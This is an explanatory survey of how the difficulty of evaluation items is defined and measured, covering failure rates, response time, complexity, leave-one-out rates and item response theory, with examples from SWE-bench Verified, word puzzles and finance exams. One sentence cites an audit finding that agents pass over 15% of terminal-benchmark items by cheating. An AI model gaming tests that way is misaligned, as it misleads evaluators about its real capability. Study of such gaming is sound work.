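# Defining the difficulty of an evaluation item: by a group's results, by performance and by complexity

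## Items, solvers and three ways to define difficulty

In testing, the difficulty of a question is a measure of how hard it is to answer correctly. Schools, psychologists and developers of artificial intelligence (AI) all use such measures, but compute them in different ways. One way is to count how many members of a group fail. Another is to time the people who succeed. A third is to ignore test results and examine the question itself, including how long it is, how many steps its solution takes, or how elaborate a method it requires. These measures often rank questions in roughly the same order, but a question can be hard by one definition and easy by another.

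An *item* (or *instance*) is one question or problem in a test. A *task* is a kind of problem from which an examiner can draw many items. For example, addition is a task, and 30 + 0 is one of its items. *Universal Psychometrics Tasks* (Hernández-Orallo, 2015) describes each task partly by how its items are generated, such as by picking numbers uniformly from a range for addition, or by using a random puzzle generator for sudoku. A *solver* is a person, AI model or agent that attempts an item. An *agent* is a model with tools that acts over many steps. A *benchmark* is a set of items on which developers compare AI models.

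Test results can be recorded in a *response matrix*, a table with one row per solver and one column per item. The five items below come from *Complexity and Difficulty of Items in Learning Systems*, a review by Pelánek, Effenberger and Čechák of how educational software handles hard and easy exercises. The four solvers (two people, Ana and Ben, and two AI models, M and N) and their results are made up. A 1 marks a correct answer and a 0 a wrong one, and the last row and column give the totals.

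| | A: capital of France, from three options | B: 3x − 1 = 14, x = ? | C: three squares of chocolate a day; how many a week? | D: 2³ + 3² − 2 × 3 = ? | E: ways to arrange the letters of "Rococo" | Items solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| Ben | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Model M | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Model N | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Share who fail | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | |

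### What a difficulty figure is for

One use of difficulty is in choosing items. Item A doesn't separate these four solvers, because all of them get it right, and an item they all failed wouldn't either. *The Shared Word* (2026) checks for such items in its benchmark of Dutch word puzzles. Across 27 model conditions, only four puzzles were never solved and only four were always solved, so most of the puzzles help distinguish one model from another. Other developers deliberately select hard items. *LingLanMedBench* (2026), a benchmark for traditional Chinese medicine, has a "hard" subset of the 400 most difficult items in each of 13 tasks, ranked by the scores of 14 models. Adaptive tests choose each item based on the solver's earlier answers, which requires estimates of the items' difficulty beforehand.

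Difficulty also matters for comparing solvers, because an average score depends on the mix of items. Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty*, describe two models that do equally well on easy questions and very differently on hard ones. Suppose, for example, that both models solve 90% of easy items, while one solves 60% of hard items and the other 30%. Their scores differ by 3 points if one item in ten is hard, and by 15 points if half are. Sun and colleagues add that when developers track a model during training, the score barely moves if the model improves only on items of a difficulty the benchmark doesn't include.

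Item difficulty also helps an evaluator interpret a failure. Ana and model M both solve four items out of five. Ana misses E, which most of the group misses, while M solves E but misses C, a multiplication that everyone else gets right. An evaluator who knew only the totals would treat the two as equals, though only M's error needs explaining. Real models make similar errors. *Orthographic Constraint Satisfaction and Human Difficulty Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025) compares people and models on word puzzles with spelling constraints. More than 83% of people found "loll" and "illicit", but the models missed each of them 98.3% of the time, although the words were clearly in their vocabulary.

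### One item, three definitions

Item D, 2³ + 3² − 2 × 3, is enough to show how the definitions differ.

Two of the four solvers fail D, so its failure rate is 0.5. *Population-based difficulty* generalises this to the result one should expect from a solver drawn from a stated *reference population*. The population must be stated because an item's difficulty can change with it. D's failure rate is also 0.5 for the two people alone and for the two models alone, but C's is 0 for the people and 0.5 for the models. Difficulty can also differ between groups of humans. *From Evaluated Models to Evaluation Aids* (2026) reports two university programming exams from the autumn of 2021 with highly overlapping items. One group of students had a mean pass rate of 0.690 and the other 0.377. The items can hardly account for a gap that size, so most of it must come from who sat the exam. Populations of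 AI models also keep changing. Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, call them a "very volatile" reference point and propose using the world's human population instead.

Other results besides success and failure are worth recording. Pelánek and colleagues list the median response time, the number of attempts and how often students take a hint. Time is especially useful for logic puzzles, because nearly everyone finishes both the easy and the extremely easy ones, which leaves the share of unfinished attempts close to zero for both. *Performance-based difficulty* covers any measure taken from observed results, including those of a single solver. If Ana takes 12 seconds on B and 40 seconds on D, then D is harder for her, regardless of how others perform.

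*Complexity-based difficulty* can be measured without any results. One measure is the number of operations, which is five for D (two powers, a product, a sum and a difference). Counting distinct concepts instead gives four (exponentiation, multiplication, addition and subtraction), or three if addition and subtraction count as one. More theoretical versions define difficulty by the shortest or fastest method that solves the item, or by the effort of finding such a method.

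These labels overlap. Population-based difficulty is a kind of performance-based difficulty, since it is an expectation over results. Papers also use the word "difficulty" for different quantities, some of which rise as items get easier and others as items get harder. In classical test theory, a statistical theory of psychological tests, "item difficulty" is the proportion of *correct* answers, so a higher figure means an easier item. *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers* (2026), a study of how misleading cues sway models, follows the same convention. Its "difficulty score" for an item is the fraction of the other models that answer it correctly. The study has four models, and a score of 1 marks the easiest items. *LingLanMedBench* uses a figure that rises as the models' mean score falls. It is one minus the mean score, plus half the variance of the models' scores. If every model gets half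 marks on an item, the figure is 0.5. If half the models get full marks and half get nothing, the mean is the same but the figure rises to 0.625. The figure therefore combines how badly models do with how much they disagree, which is reasonable for picking a challenging subset but makes it hard to interpret as difficulty alone.

*WirelessBench* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that work on wireless networks, calculates "item difficulty" without using any results. Its index is a weighted sum of the number of reasoning steps, the number of distinct operations and the number of knowledge domains or tool outputs that an item requires, with weights that the developers chose for each task. The index correlates with the share of models that fail an item at 0.61, 0.58 and 0.67 on the benchmark's three tasks. Squaring those correlations shows that it accounts for only about a third to a bit under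 half of the variation in that share. Human judgements of difficulty also partly agree with model results. *An Interpretable and Scalable Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models* (2026) compares difficulties fitted from model results with the levels from 1 to 5 that people assigned to the mathematics problems of the MATH-500 benchmark. The median fitted difficulty mostly rises with the assigned level, with exceptions such as level 1 in geometry and level 3 in intermediate algebra.

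### Complexity is not the same as difficulty

Pelánek and colleagues propose calling a measure that uses only the item's description a measure of complexity, and one that uses only data on students' performance a measure of difficulty. They would therefore not call the *WirelessBench* index a difficulty measure.

Their main example is a set of exercises in which beginners read a program and work out what it does. Suppose a teacher wants to order these exercises. Sorting by complexity can put a hard exercise near the start because it uses only a few simple programming concepts. (A program that swaps two numbers by adding and subtracting them would be an example. It uses only arithmetic and assignment, but the reader has to keep track of both values through every line.) Sorting by difficulty can put an exercise with advanced concepts near the start because the form of the question gives the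 answer away. Neither order is what the teacher wants, and Pelánek and colleagues suggest a suitable combination of the two.

The two kinds of measure agree much more closely for some tasks than for others. In the sliding-block puzzle Rush Hour, the length of the solution path correlates at 0.77 with the median time people need. In Sokoban, where the player pushes boxes around a warehouse, the correlation is 0.19. Help within an item can also make the measures disagree. For example, a half-written program makes a coding exercise longer to read but easier to solve.

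Pelánek and colleagues acknowledge that the rule has limits. Whether addition and subtraction count as one concept or two may depend on the students' age, so a measure that seems to concern only the item can include an assumption about the population. Conversely, statistical models can remove some of the particular group's influence from a performance measure. In practice, measures lie along a spectrum. The rule still seems worth keeping, because it requires authors to disclose which data they used to calculate difficulty.

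*Complexity distribution of agent policies* (Hernández-Orallo, 2013) similarly distinguishes complexity from difficulty. Complexity is usually a property of a problem's statement and solution, while difficulty is a property of the process of getting from one to the other. In one of the paper's examples, an environment emits a long random string of zeros and ones, and the solver earns a reward for repeating each digit as it appears. The correct sequence of actions is as random as the string, so it has no short description, but the problem is easy because the solver only has to copy. Chess, by contrast, has rules that fit on a page, but its best moves are very hard to find.

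The same paper surveys where researchers have looked for difficulty, and finds three places.

To measure complexity, psychologists have counted how many elements a person must hold in mind at once, robotics researchers have used the size of a maze, and mathematicians have used Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces an object. Measures built around human memory can mislead when the solver is a machine, since many tasks that people find very hard are easy for machines, and vice versa. Description length is informative in only one direction. If an environment has a short description, then some best sequence of actions also has a fairly short one: "simulate the environment, try every sequence and keep the best". This program may take an astronomical time to run, as it would for chess. But a long description of the environment implies nothing about the length of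 the solution's description, as the copying example shows.

One can judge an item's difficulty from its search space, for example by asking what share of all possible paths through a maze reach the exit. Researchers who evolve solutions by computer ask whether the space contains many near-solutions that don't lead to a real solution, or a single good solution like a needle in a haystack. But the answer depends heavily on how the problem is represented. Two programmers who encode the same problem differently, or allow different changes from one candidate solution to the next, can arrive at very different difficulties for it.

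Psychometrics, the science of psychological measurement, defines an item's difficulty by the results of a group of solvers. Its main tool, item response theory, uses those results to estimate both the solvers' abilities and the items' difficulties. Hernández-Orallo notes that this is circular, because calibrating items requires people of known ability, and their ability is known from earlier tests. Psychometricians deal with the circularity by refining both sets of estimates over successive rounds, but this procedure does not explain why an item is hard.

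Hernández-Orallo proposes combining the first and third approaches by looking at *policies*, the programs or methods that solvers follow. An environment is easy if many simple policies do well in it.

### A criterion for performance-based measures

Given several candidate measures, an evaluator needs some way to say which is better. In 2022 Martínez-Plumed, Castellano and colleagues, in *When AI Difficulty is Easy*, offered a criterion. They define difficulty as a metric $h$ that decreases with the expected performance of a customary system, and hold that a good metric maximises

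$$\mathbb{E}_{x_i,\,x_j,\,m}\big[\,h(x_i) < h(x_j) \Rightarrow R(m,x_i) > R(m,x_j)\,\big]$$

Here $x_i$ and $x_j$ are two items, $m$ is a solver drawn from a reference population, and $R$ is the solver's result. If the metric ranks one item as easier than another, a solver from the population should do better on the easier one. The paper stresses the choice of population, which makes the metric human-centred if the solvers are humans and AI-centred if they are a collection of AI techniques. It treats difficulty as a matter of conformity, so a capable system that fails an easy item stands out as non-conforming.

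The simplest metric they consider is the average error, shown in the last row of the table above. A solver like M, which fails an easy item but solves the hardest, can make that average unstable. They therefore prefer item response theory, which gives more weight to solvers whose results fit the general pattern. They also train estimators that predict difficulty from an item's features.

The formula as printed is flawed because it gives a perfect score of 1 to a useless metric that assigns every item the same difficulty. Such a metric never ranks one item below another, so the "if" part of the formula is always false, and in logic "if P then Q" is true whenever P is false. (This objection is editorial and does not come from Martínez-Plumed and colleagues.)

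In the table, five items give 20 ordered pairs, which makes 80 cases with four solvers. By average error, the first item of the pair is strictly easier in 36 of these cases, and the solver does strictly better on that item in 16 of the 36. The other 44 cases count as true by default. The average error therefore scores 60 out of 80, or 0.75, which is lower than the constant's score.

The verbal definition already excludes a constant, which does not decrease with anything. The natural fix is to count only pairs that the metric ranks differently. The average error then scores 16 out of 36, or 0.44, and the constant gets no score. The 0.44 looks poor mainly because of ties, because in 18 of the remaining 20 cases the solver gets both items right or both wrong. The other two cases are real reversals, and both come from M, which fails C but solves D and E. Using each solver's probability of success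 for $R$, instead of a single right or wrong answer, would remove most of the ties.

Even after this correction, a metric can raise its score by ranking fewer pairs. A metric that ranks E as harder than the other four items, and those four as equal, scores 9 out of 16, or 0.56. This is higher than the score of the average error, although the metric contains less information. A fair comparison between two metrics has to use the same pairs for both.

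## The share of a group that fails: coding tasks and word puzzles

The last row of the table of Ana, Ben and the two models gives each item's failure rate. For an item $i$ and a reference population $M$, the formula is

$$D_M(i) = \frac{\text{solvers in } M \text{ who fail item } i}{\text{solvers in } M \text{ who attempt item } i}$$

When results are missing, an item's failure rate depends on whether they are left out or counted as failures. Item D has a rate of 0.5 because two of the four solvers, Ben and model N, fail it. If N had never attempted D, leaving out the missing result would give one failure in three attempts, or 0.33, while counting it as a failure would keep the rate at 0.5. Leaving out missing results avoids counting failures that never happened, but if only strong solvers attempted an item, it will look easier than it would for the whole group.

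### Coding agents on SWE-bench Verified

*DARE* (Lee, Jung and Nam, 2026) applies this formula to software repair. Its reference data come from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 items that professional developers have reviewed. Each item is a real problem report from GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The agent gets the report and the code as it stood before the fix, and must write a change that passes the item's tests.

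Public records for the benchmark cover 175 agent configurations. A configuration is a model plus a scaffold, the software that lets the model read files, run commands and edit code. Lee and colleagues use only the 125 configurations that attempted all 500 items, so every item's failure rate has the same denominator. An item that 50 of the 125 configurations fail has a difficulty of 0.4.

To find out how much the ranking of items depends on the choice of agents, Lee and colleagues split the configurations into two groups in four different ways. For each split, they computed all 500 failure rates in each group and compared the two lists using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when the items are in the same order in both lists and 0 when the orders are unrelated.

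| Split by | The two groups | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Provider | 12 configurations with OpenAI models, 9 with Anthropic models, all using the scaffold mini-SWE-agent | 0.808 |
| Scaffold | 41 using mini-SWE-agent, 84 using others | 0.914 |
| Submission date | before and after the median date | 0.921 |
| Performance | above and below the median solve rate | 0.894 |

The lowest correlation comes from the smallest groups. Nine agents can produce only ten different failure rates (0, 1/9, 2/9 and so on), so 500 items share ten values, and Lee and colleagues attribute part of the lower correlation to this coarseness. I think the performance split is the more demanding test, because weak agents might have failed for different reasons than strong ones. They mostly did not, since the weaker half failed more often but the items ranked in roughly the same order of difficulty for both halves.

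Lee and colleagues take this as evidence that agents share a difficulty structure, but they write that a difficulty level describes "the target benchmark's agent population rather than a population-independent task property". Even within one project, the population is 125 configurations for SWE-bench Verified but only 20 for a newer set of 300 items, so a failure rate of 0.6 doesn't mean the same thing on both. To put predicted failure rates on each set's own scale, Lee and colleagues use the results of two agents that had attempted items from every set.

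A list of leaderboard entries is also an odd population, because developers choose what to submit and a model that appears in several scaffolds counts several times. Lin, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *FinExam-10K*, deal with a similar problem by weighting. Their benchmark has 10,198 multiple-choice questions aligned with two professional finance qualifications. Seventeen models answered all of them, ten through their providers' services and seven on local hardware. To keep the larger group from dominating, they average the share of correct answers within each group and then average the two results. Suppose that all ten hosted models and two of the seven local ones solve an item. The plain share is 12/17, or 0.71, which counts as easy under their threshold of two thirds. The balanced share is 0.64, which counts as medium. Both methods put 95.8% of the items in the same band. Lin and colleagues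 note that their 17 models are a deliberately broad panel and not a random sample of language models, so the statistics don't extend to models in general.

### People and models on the same words

Agreement among coding agents is weak evidence about whether people would agree with them. *Spelling Bee*, a daily word puzzle in the *New York Times*, allows a direct comparison of people and models. The player gets seven letters, one of them mandatory, and lists as many words of four letters or more as possible. *Orthographic Constraint Satisfaction and Human Difficulty Alignment in Large Language Models* covers 58 puzzles from June and July 2025, with 10,000 human solvers for each. The items are 2,710 solution words, and a word that appears in two puzzles counts as two items because the surrounding letters affect how easy it is to spot. Human difficulty is the share of solvers who miss the word,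 and it ranges from 0.03 to 0.97. Model difficulty is the same measure for the models, which ran in 39 configurations.

Difficulty for people and difficulty for models agree only modestly. For four Qwen3 models of increasing size, the rank correlation between human difficulty and the model's misses is 0.28 to 0.30, so making the model larger barely changes it. The correlation is 0.36 for a fifth Qwen3 model with a different architecture, 0.41 for GPT-5-mini and 0.42 for Claude Haiku 4.5. The disagreement is extreme for some words, such as "data", which about 91% of people find and the models miss 94% of the time, and "papa", for which the figures are 89% and 96%. Length also affects the models more than people. From four-letter words to words of seven letters or more, human success falls by a factor of 1.3, while the models' success falls by a factor of between 1.5 and 71.

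These correlations probably understate the agreement between models and people somewhat. They use each model's best setting, where each word seems to be either found or missed, and two values can't fully match the finely graded human results. If a model finds a share $p$ of the words, its highest possible rank correlation is about $\sqrt{3p(1-p)}$. GPT-5-mini finds 68%, so its correlation would be about 0.81 if it missed exactly the words people find hardest, and its actual 0.41 is about half of that. The human figures are also imperfect, because the platform offers optional hints.

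Measuring difficulty for machines with a group of models instead of a single one gives more gradations. In *When Does Confidence Reveal Problem Difficulty?*, Bao, Cui and colleagues (2026) computed the failure rates of eight models on two sets of 500 mathematics problems and compared them with difficulty labels from people. The correlations were 0.354 on one set and 0.535 on the other. Both are still far below the correlations of 0.81 to 0.92 between groups of coding agents, although this study used a different kind of item and smaller groups.

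The gap may widen as models get better. Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, trained simple predictors, called probes, to estimate a model's chance of success from its internal activations before it starts to answer. For GPT-OSS-20B on competition mathematics, the correlation between the probe's predicted difficulty and the difficulty for students fell from about 0.65 at low reasoning effort to about 0.45 at high effort. Lugoloobi and colleagues interpret this as what is hard for the model growing less similar to what is hard for people. Some of the drop could be noise, though, because the correlation between the probes' predictions and the model's actual success rate on the same problems also fell, from 0.58 to 0.40.

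### When one ranking suits every solver

A failure rate puts all items in a single ranking. That ranking fits a solver if she never fails an item while solving one ranked as harder. The items she solves then form an unbroken run from the easy end up to some stopping point. If the ranking fits two solvers, the one who stops earlier has solved a subset of what the other has solved. One ranking can therefore fit every solver only if their sets of solved items are nested, meaning that for any two solvers, one set contains the other.

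Nesting is also sufficient. If the sets are nested, an item in a smaller set is also in all the larger ones, so more solvers solve it than solve an item found only in the larger sets. Sorting items by failure rate then gives an order that fits every solver. *MOOCs Meet Measurement Theory* (2015), a paper on online courses, describes this pattern, which is usually called a Guttman scale, from work that Louis Guttman published in 1950. The paper's example is a set of mathematical skills from counting up to division, where a person who has mastered division should have mastered all the skills below it.

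In the table above, Ana, Ben and model N happen to form a Guttman scale. N solves A and C, Ben solves A, B and C, and Ana solves A, B, C and D. Among the three of them, the failure rate is 0 for A and C, 1/3 for B, 2/3 for D and 1 for E.

No single ranking of items C and E by difficulty fits both Ben and model M. Ben solves C and fails E, while M does the opposite, so between them each item has a failure rate of 0.5. Ana and N both solve C and fail E, so adding them lowers C's failure rate to 0.25 and raises E's to 0.75. C is then the easier item for the majority, but still not for M. Adding three more solvers like M would reverse the order, with failure rates of 4/7 for C and 3/7 for E.

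Real results are never perfectly nested. Sun and colleagues measured the departures on 25 benchmarks by ranking the items by overall solve rate and then, model by model, counting the pairs in which the model did worse on the easier item. The share of such pairs was 5.9% on a set of competitive programming problems and 29.2% on a set of logic puzzles about ordering five objects. (A model that fails both items of a pair doesn't count as a departure, so a benchmark full of items that nearly everyone fails will tend to have a low share.)

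Some of these departures are due to luck. An agent that solves an item on 60% of its runs will sometimes fail it and solve a harder one. A fairer requirement is that the *probability* of success should fall from item to item in the same order for every solver. Testing this requires either repeated runs or a model of what luck alone would produce. *Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?* (Shi and Assunção, 2026) uses both.

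The first comparison covered seven recent models that had each attempted the SWE-bench Verified items once. When exactly one of two models solved an item, it was the weaker model in 24.6% of cases. In a larger group of 23 models, the share was 17.7%. With perfect nesting, both shares would be zero, because a weaker model would never solve an item that a stronger one fails. The group would also solve no items that its best member fails, but the best model solved 76.8% of the items, while 86.8% were solved by at least one of the seven.

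Shi and Assunção show that this isn't necessarily strong evidence that different items are hard for different models. They simulated results with the same abilities and difficulties, but with the models ranked in the same order on every item, so that only chance produced exceptions. The real figures were not significantly above the simulated ones in any of their comparisons. For example, if one model solves every item with probability 0.7 and another with probability 0.6, at least one of them solves an item with probability 1 − 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.88, even though the first model is the better choice on every item. Running the first model twice gives 0.91.

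Repeated runs test this more directly. In a separate set of results, two Llama models each attempted 522 items at least four times. Of the variation in outcomes, 53% came from the item, 42% from differences between runs of the same model on the same item, and only 4.6% from particular models being better at particular items. Such specialisation does exist. When the weaker model beat the stronger one on an item in one half of the runs, it did so again in the other half 44% of the time, compared with the 19% expected by chance. But this happened on only about 15 of the 522 items. Two older models from one family are weak evidence for agents in general, and Shi and Assunção say that their simulation can't prove specialisation absent. Still, together with the correlations in *DARE*, these results suggest that one ranking fits coding agents fairly well. It would fit a mixed population of people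 and models on *Spelling Bee* much worse.

### Stronger agents and ties

Even if the order of items is stable, the figures aren't. Suppose that 125 earlier agents have attempted five items, and that 75 stronger agents then join the population. (The numbers are made up.)

| Item | Failures among 125 earlier agents | Failures among 75 later agents | Rate for all 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 10 (0.08) | 0 (0) | 0.05 |
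| Q | 40 (0.32) | 0 (0) | 0.20 |
| R | 80 (0.64) | 15 (0.20) | 0.475 |
| S | 125 (1) | 30 (0.40) | 0.775 |
| T | 125 (1) | 75 (1) | 1 |

Item R's failure rate falls from 0.64 to 0.475, although the item itself is unchanged. *DARE* divides failure rates into five equal levels, so R would drop from the fourth level to the third. If only the later agents were counted, R's failure rate would be 0.20.

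The table also has ties at both ends. The earlier agents' results don't separate S from T, because all of those agents fail both. The later agents' results separate S from T but not P from Q. Q has a higher failure rate than P across all 200 agents only because the earlier results are included. Removing the old agents to keep the population current loses that information, but keeping them produces a failure rate that doesn't describe any current group of agents.

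Saturation of this kind is well under way. Lee and colleagues cite reported solve rates on SWE-bench Verified of 33.2% in 2024 and 80.9% by early 2026. Shi and Assunção's data include 64 items that none of the seven models solves. These items all have a failure rate of 1, although some may be only slightly too hard for the models and others far too hard. Sun and colleagues measure how much an item helps to tell models apart with the formula $4p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the share of successes. It gives 1 for an item that half the population solves, 0.19 for an item like P that 95% solve, and 0 for one that everybody or nobody solves. They also object that raw failure rates ignore how capable the failing models are. Statistical models of the whole response matrix can correct for this.

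### One solver and repeated runs

The reference population can shrink to a single solver. A language model usually picks its words partly at random, so the same model can solve an item on one run and fail it on the next. Lugoloobi and colleagues define a model's expected success rate on a question as its probability of answering correctly, and estimate it by the share of correct answers in $K$ runs:

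$$\hat{s} = \frac{\text{correct answers in } K \text{ runs}}{K}$$

The single-solver difficulty is then $1-\hat{s}$. The estimate $\hat{s}$ comes from 50 runs per question for smaller models but only 5 for GPT-OSS-20B, so the difficulty for that model can take only six values.

They call difficulty "subjective" because it depends on who faces the question and what counts as success. If a model solves an item on 30% of its runs, the difficulty is 0.7 for a single attempt. If one success in five attempts is enough, the chance of failing is 0.7⁵, or about 0.17. A comparison of difficulty for two models therefore has to use the same success rule for both.

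One model's failure rate on a problem helps predict whether another of its answers to that problem will fail. *It's the Problem, Not the Path* (2026) examines 192,315 answers by the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 to 91,573 problems. It predicts whether each answer fails from the model's results on its other attempts at the same problem, without using the text of the question or answer. For 92% of the problems, there is only one other attempt. This method reaches an AUROC of 0.873. AUROC is the chance that a predictor rates a randomly chosen failure as more likely to fail than a randomly chosen success, so guessing scores 0.5.

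Difficulty defined as the share of runs that fail is circular when used to explain those failures. If a model fails an item on nine runs out of ten, saying that the item has a difficulty of 0.9 for this model only repeats that the model usually fails it. Leaving out the run in question, as in the DeepSeek-R1 analysis, prevents the prediction from using the result it is meant to predict, but the difficulty score still comes from the same model's other failures, which also need explaining.

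A milder version of the same problem affects groups. Suppose every result is a coin toss, so no item is harder than any other. A solver's failures will still correlate with the group's failure rates, because each rate includes her own result. With $n$ solvers the expected correlation is $1/\sqrt{n}$, which is 0.5 for four solvers, 0.24 for 17 and 0.09 for 125. In a small panel, much of the apparent link between difficulty and a solver's failures can be an artefact.

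The usual remedy is to leave that solver out. The difficulty of item $i$ for the purpose of judging model $m$ becomes the failure rate among all the others:

$$D_{M\setminus\{m\}}(i) = \frac{1}{|M|-1}\sum_{m' \in M,\; m' \neq m} \mathbf{1}[\,m' \text{ fails } i\,]$$

The symbol $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. In the coin-toss case, the expected correlation is now zero. In the table of Ana, Ben and the two models, leaving out M changes the rate for C from 0.25 to 0 and the rate for E from 0.75 to 1. The ordinary rates include M's own results, which makes those results look less unusual than they are.

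Bao and colleagues use this leave-one-out score to test whether a model's inconsistent answers to an item indicate how hard the item is for other models. They reworded each problem in seven ways and measured how often the model's answers disagreed. Even among problems that the model had originally answered correctly, disagreement rose with the other models' failure rate, with correlations of 0.42 and 0.55 on the two sets. An ordinary failure rate would have counted the model's own correct answer on each of these problems.

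*When Models Defer to Wrong Answers* leaves out the target model when defining difficulty, for a related reason. The study counts how often a model abandons a correct answer after a misleading hint. An item enters the count only if the model first answers it correctly, so that answer shouldn't also be used to measure the item's difficulty. But this leaves only three models to define difficulty, and the "hard" group contains only the items that all three fail.

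One drawback of the remedy is that each model now has its own difficulty scale, so two models may have slightly different sets of "hard" items. Lin and colleagues, who recompute their bands for each of the 17 models, report that the band sizes vary a little, though removing any one model leaves the ordering almost unchanged (the lowest correlation with the full panel is 0.983). Some of the circularity also remains if another model from the same family stays in the panel and makes the same mistakes.

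Shi and Assunção scored each SWE-bench Verified item by the share of 16 outside models that fail it, then used the score to predict the failures of seven other models. It reached an AUROC of 0.92, while predictors based on the agent's steps reached 0.62 to 0.63. But the score is the same for every run on an item, so when one model solves the item and another fails it, the score identifies the failure no better than chance.

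### Whether failures measure a true difficulty

Ivan Bercovich reviews items for Terminal Bench, a benchmark in which agents work through a computer's command line, and takes a different view of all these figures. In *What Makes a Good Terminal-Agent Benchmark Task* (2026), Bercovich writes that "there is a true measure of difficulty" and that reviewers are trying to estimate it. On this view, tests on models are "the best diagnostic we have" but don't define difficulty, so a failure rate can misstate it.

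The share of agents that fail an item can be a misleading measure of its difficulty. An agent may fail because the instructions leave out something that only the item's author knew, or because it put a dollar sign in a field where the tests required a plain number. Bercovich calls the second kind of difficulty clerical, and wants difficulty to be conceptual, a matter of finding the right approach. A low failure rate may also only mean that the tests are easy to cheat. Bercovich cites an audit of five public benchmarks for such agents, which found that agents could pass more than 15% of the items by cheating.

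*FinExam-10K* shows how large the first problem can be. All 17 models fail 188 of its items, but only 47 of those contain everything needed to solve them. The others refer to a table, figure or case description that got separated from the question. In an early check, 17 of 30 items classed as hard by their failure rates had missing material, compared with 1 of 30 easy items. The failure rates are accurate for these items as the models saw them, but they are a poor measure of how hard the financial reasoning is.

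An evaluator can call a broken item's failure rate misleading because the item isn't the one its author meant to set, without assuming a true difficulty that is independent of all solvers. *From Static Benchmarks to Dynamic Protocol* (2026) defines difficulty as the probability that one "student" model fails an item, given that another model has checked the item and found it sound. This definition accounts for defective items but still depends on the solver.

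Bercovich's own examples also make it hard to defend a single true value for difficulty. He notes that a language model can cross-reference a million lines of logs in seconds, which would take a person days, while an interactive text menu that people find easy can stop an agent completely. The person and the agent each solve items that the other doesn't, so no single order of the two items suits both. Terminal Bench 3 avoids this problem by taking human experts as its starting point, which amounts to choosing a reference population.

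*Measurements of collective machine intelligence* (2013) argues explicitly against universal difficulty. In its simulation, a parameter sets how hard each of three problems is for an ordinary agent. When nine of the twelve agents specialise in the hardest problem and the other three in the middle one, the group's accuracy is 87.0% on the hardest problem, 85.25% on the middle one and 83.9% on the easiest. Because the specialisation was built into the simulation, the result shows only that such a reversal is possible, but this is enough to refute the claim that one order of difficulty must hold for every population.

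A weaker reading of Bercovich is still possible. For a fixed population, such as all competent agents of a given year, an item has an expected failure rate, which any finite test only estimates. That rate is "true" in the sense that an estimate from a particular sample can be wrong. Bercovich seems to want more, since he separates conceptual difficulty from other reasons for failure, which no count of failures can do. *Analysing Results from AI Benchmarks* (2018) suggests a possible basis for a stronger definition. It proposes deriving difficulty from the tasks themselves, because difficulties estimated from a population have to be re-estimated when the population changes significantly. A figure derived from the tasks would stay the same however good the agents became.

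## Difficulty fitted from a table of results: item response theory on 25 benchmarks

A failure rate doesn't account for the solvers' ability, so it is most misleading when different solvers attempt different items. Suppose strong solvers would fail item X 27% of the time and item Y 12% of the time, while weak solvers would fail X 88% of the time and Y 73% of the time. Y is easier for both groups. But if only the strong solvers attempt X and only the weak solvers attempt Y, the failure rates are 27% for X and 73% for Y, which makes Y seem much harder.

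Item response theory (IRT), the psychometric method mentioned earlier, corrects for this by accounting for the solvers' abilities. The figures for X and Y come from its simplest formula, with abilities of 2 and −1 for the two groups and difficulties of 1 for X and 0 for Y.

### One, two or three numbers per item

The one-parameter logistic model gives each solver $j$ an ability $\theta_j$ and each item $i$ a difficulty $b_i$. The chance of success depends only on the difference between them:

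$$P_{ij} = \sigma(\theta_j - b_i), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

A solver whose ability equals the item's difficulty succeeds half the time. One unit of extra ability raises the chance to 0.73, two units to 0.88 and three to 0.95. Many authors call this the Rasch model, after the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch.

The two-parameter model adds a discrimination $a_i$, which sets how sharply the chance of success rises with ability:

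$$P_{ij} = \sigma\big(a_i(\theta_j - b_i)\big)$$

With $a_i = 2$, the chance of a correct answer rises from 0.27 to 0.73 as ability goes from half a unit below the item's difficulty to half a unit above it. With $a_i = 0.5$, the same rise requires a four-unit increase in ability.

The three-parameter model adds a floor $c_i$ for guessing:

$$P_{ij} = c_i + (1-c_i)\,\sigma\big(a_i(\theta_j - b_i)\big)$$

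On a question with four options, the floor might be 0.25. A solver whose ability equals the difficulty then succeeds 62.5% of the time, so $b_i$ is no longer the ability that gives a 50% chance of success. *Analysing Results from AI Benchmarks* applies IRT to video games and leaves the floor out, because a player who presses buttons at random should score poorly.

### Fitting the numbers

Only the response matrix is observed, so software searches for the abilities and difficulties that make the recorded results most probable. One common procedure, which *Analysing Results from AI Benchmarks* attributes to Allan Birnbaum, starts from rough abilities, such as the number of items each solver got right, and finds the item parameters that fit best. It then holds those parameters fixed, re-estimates the abilities, and repeats both steps until the estimates stabilize.

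One such step is simple enough to do by hand. Suppose that three solvers have abilities −1, 0 and 1, and two of them solve an item. In the one-parameter model, the best-fitting difficulty is the one at which the expected number of successes equals the actual number:

$$\sigma(-1-b)+\sigma(0-b)+\sigma(1-b) = 2$$

The solution is about −0.80. If only one solver had succeeded, it would be 0.80. If none had, there would be no finite solution, because a higher difficulty would always fit better. To keep the estimate finite, some analysts add a prior, which is an assumption about which difficulties are plausible.

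The equation includes the number of successes but not who succeeded. If every solver attempts every item equally often, the one-parameter model therefore ranks the items as the failure rate does. It adds only the spacing between items, which translates into chances of success. Its ranking can differ from the failure rate's only if the table is incomplete, as with X and Y. For a complete table, who failed affects the ranking only in models with a discrimination or guessing parameter.

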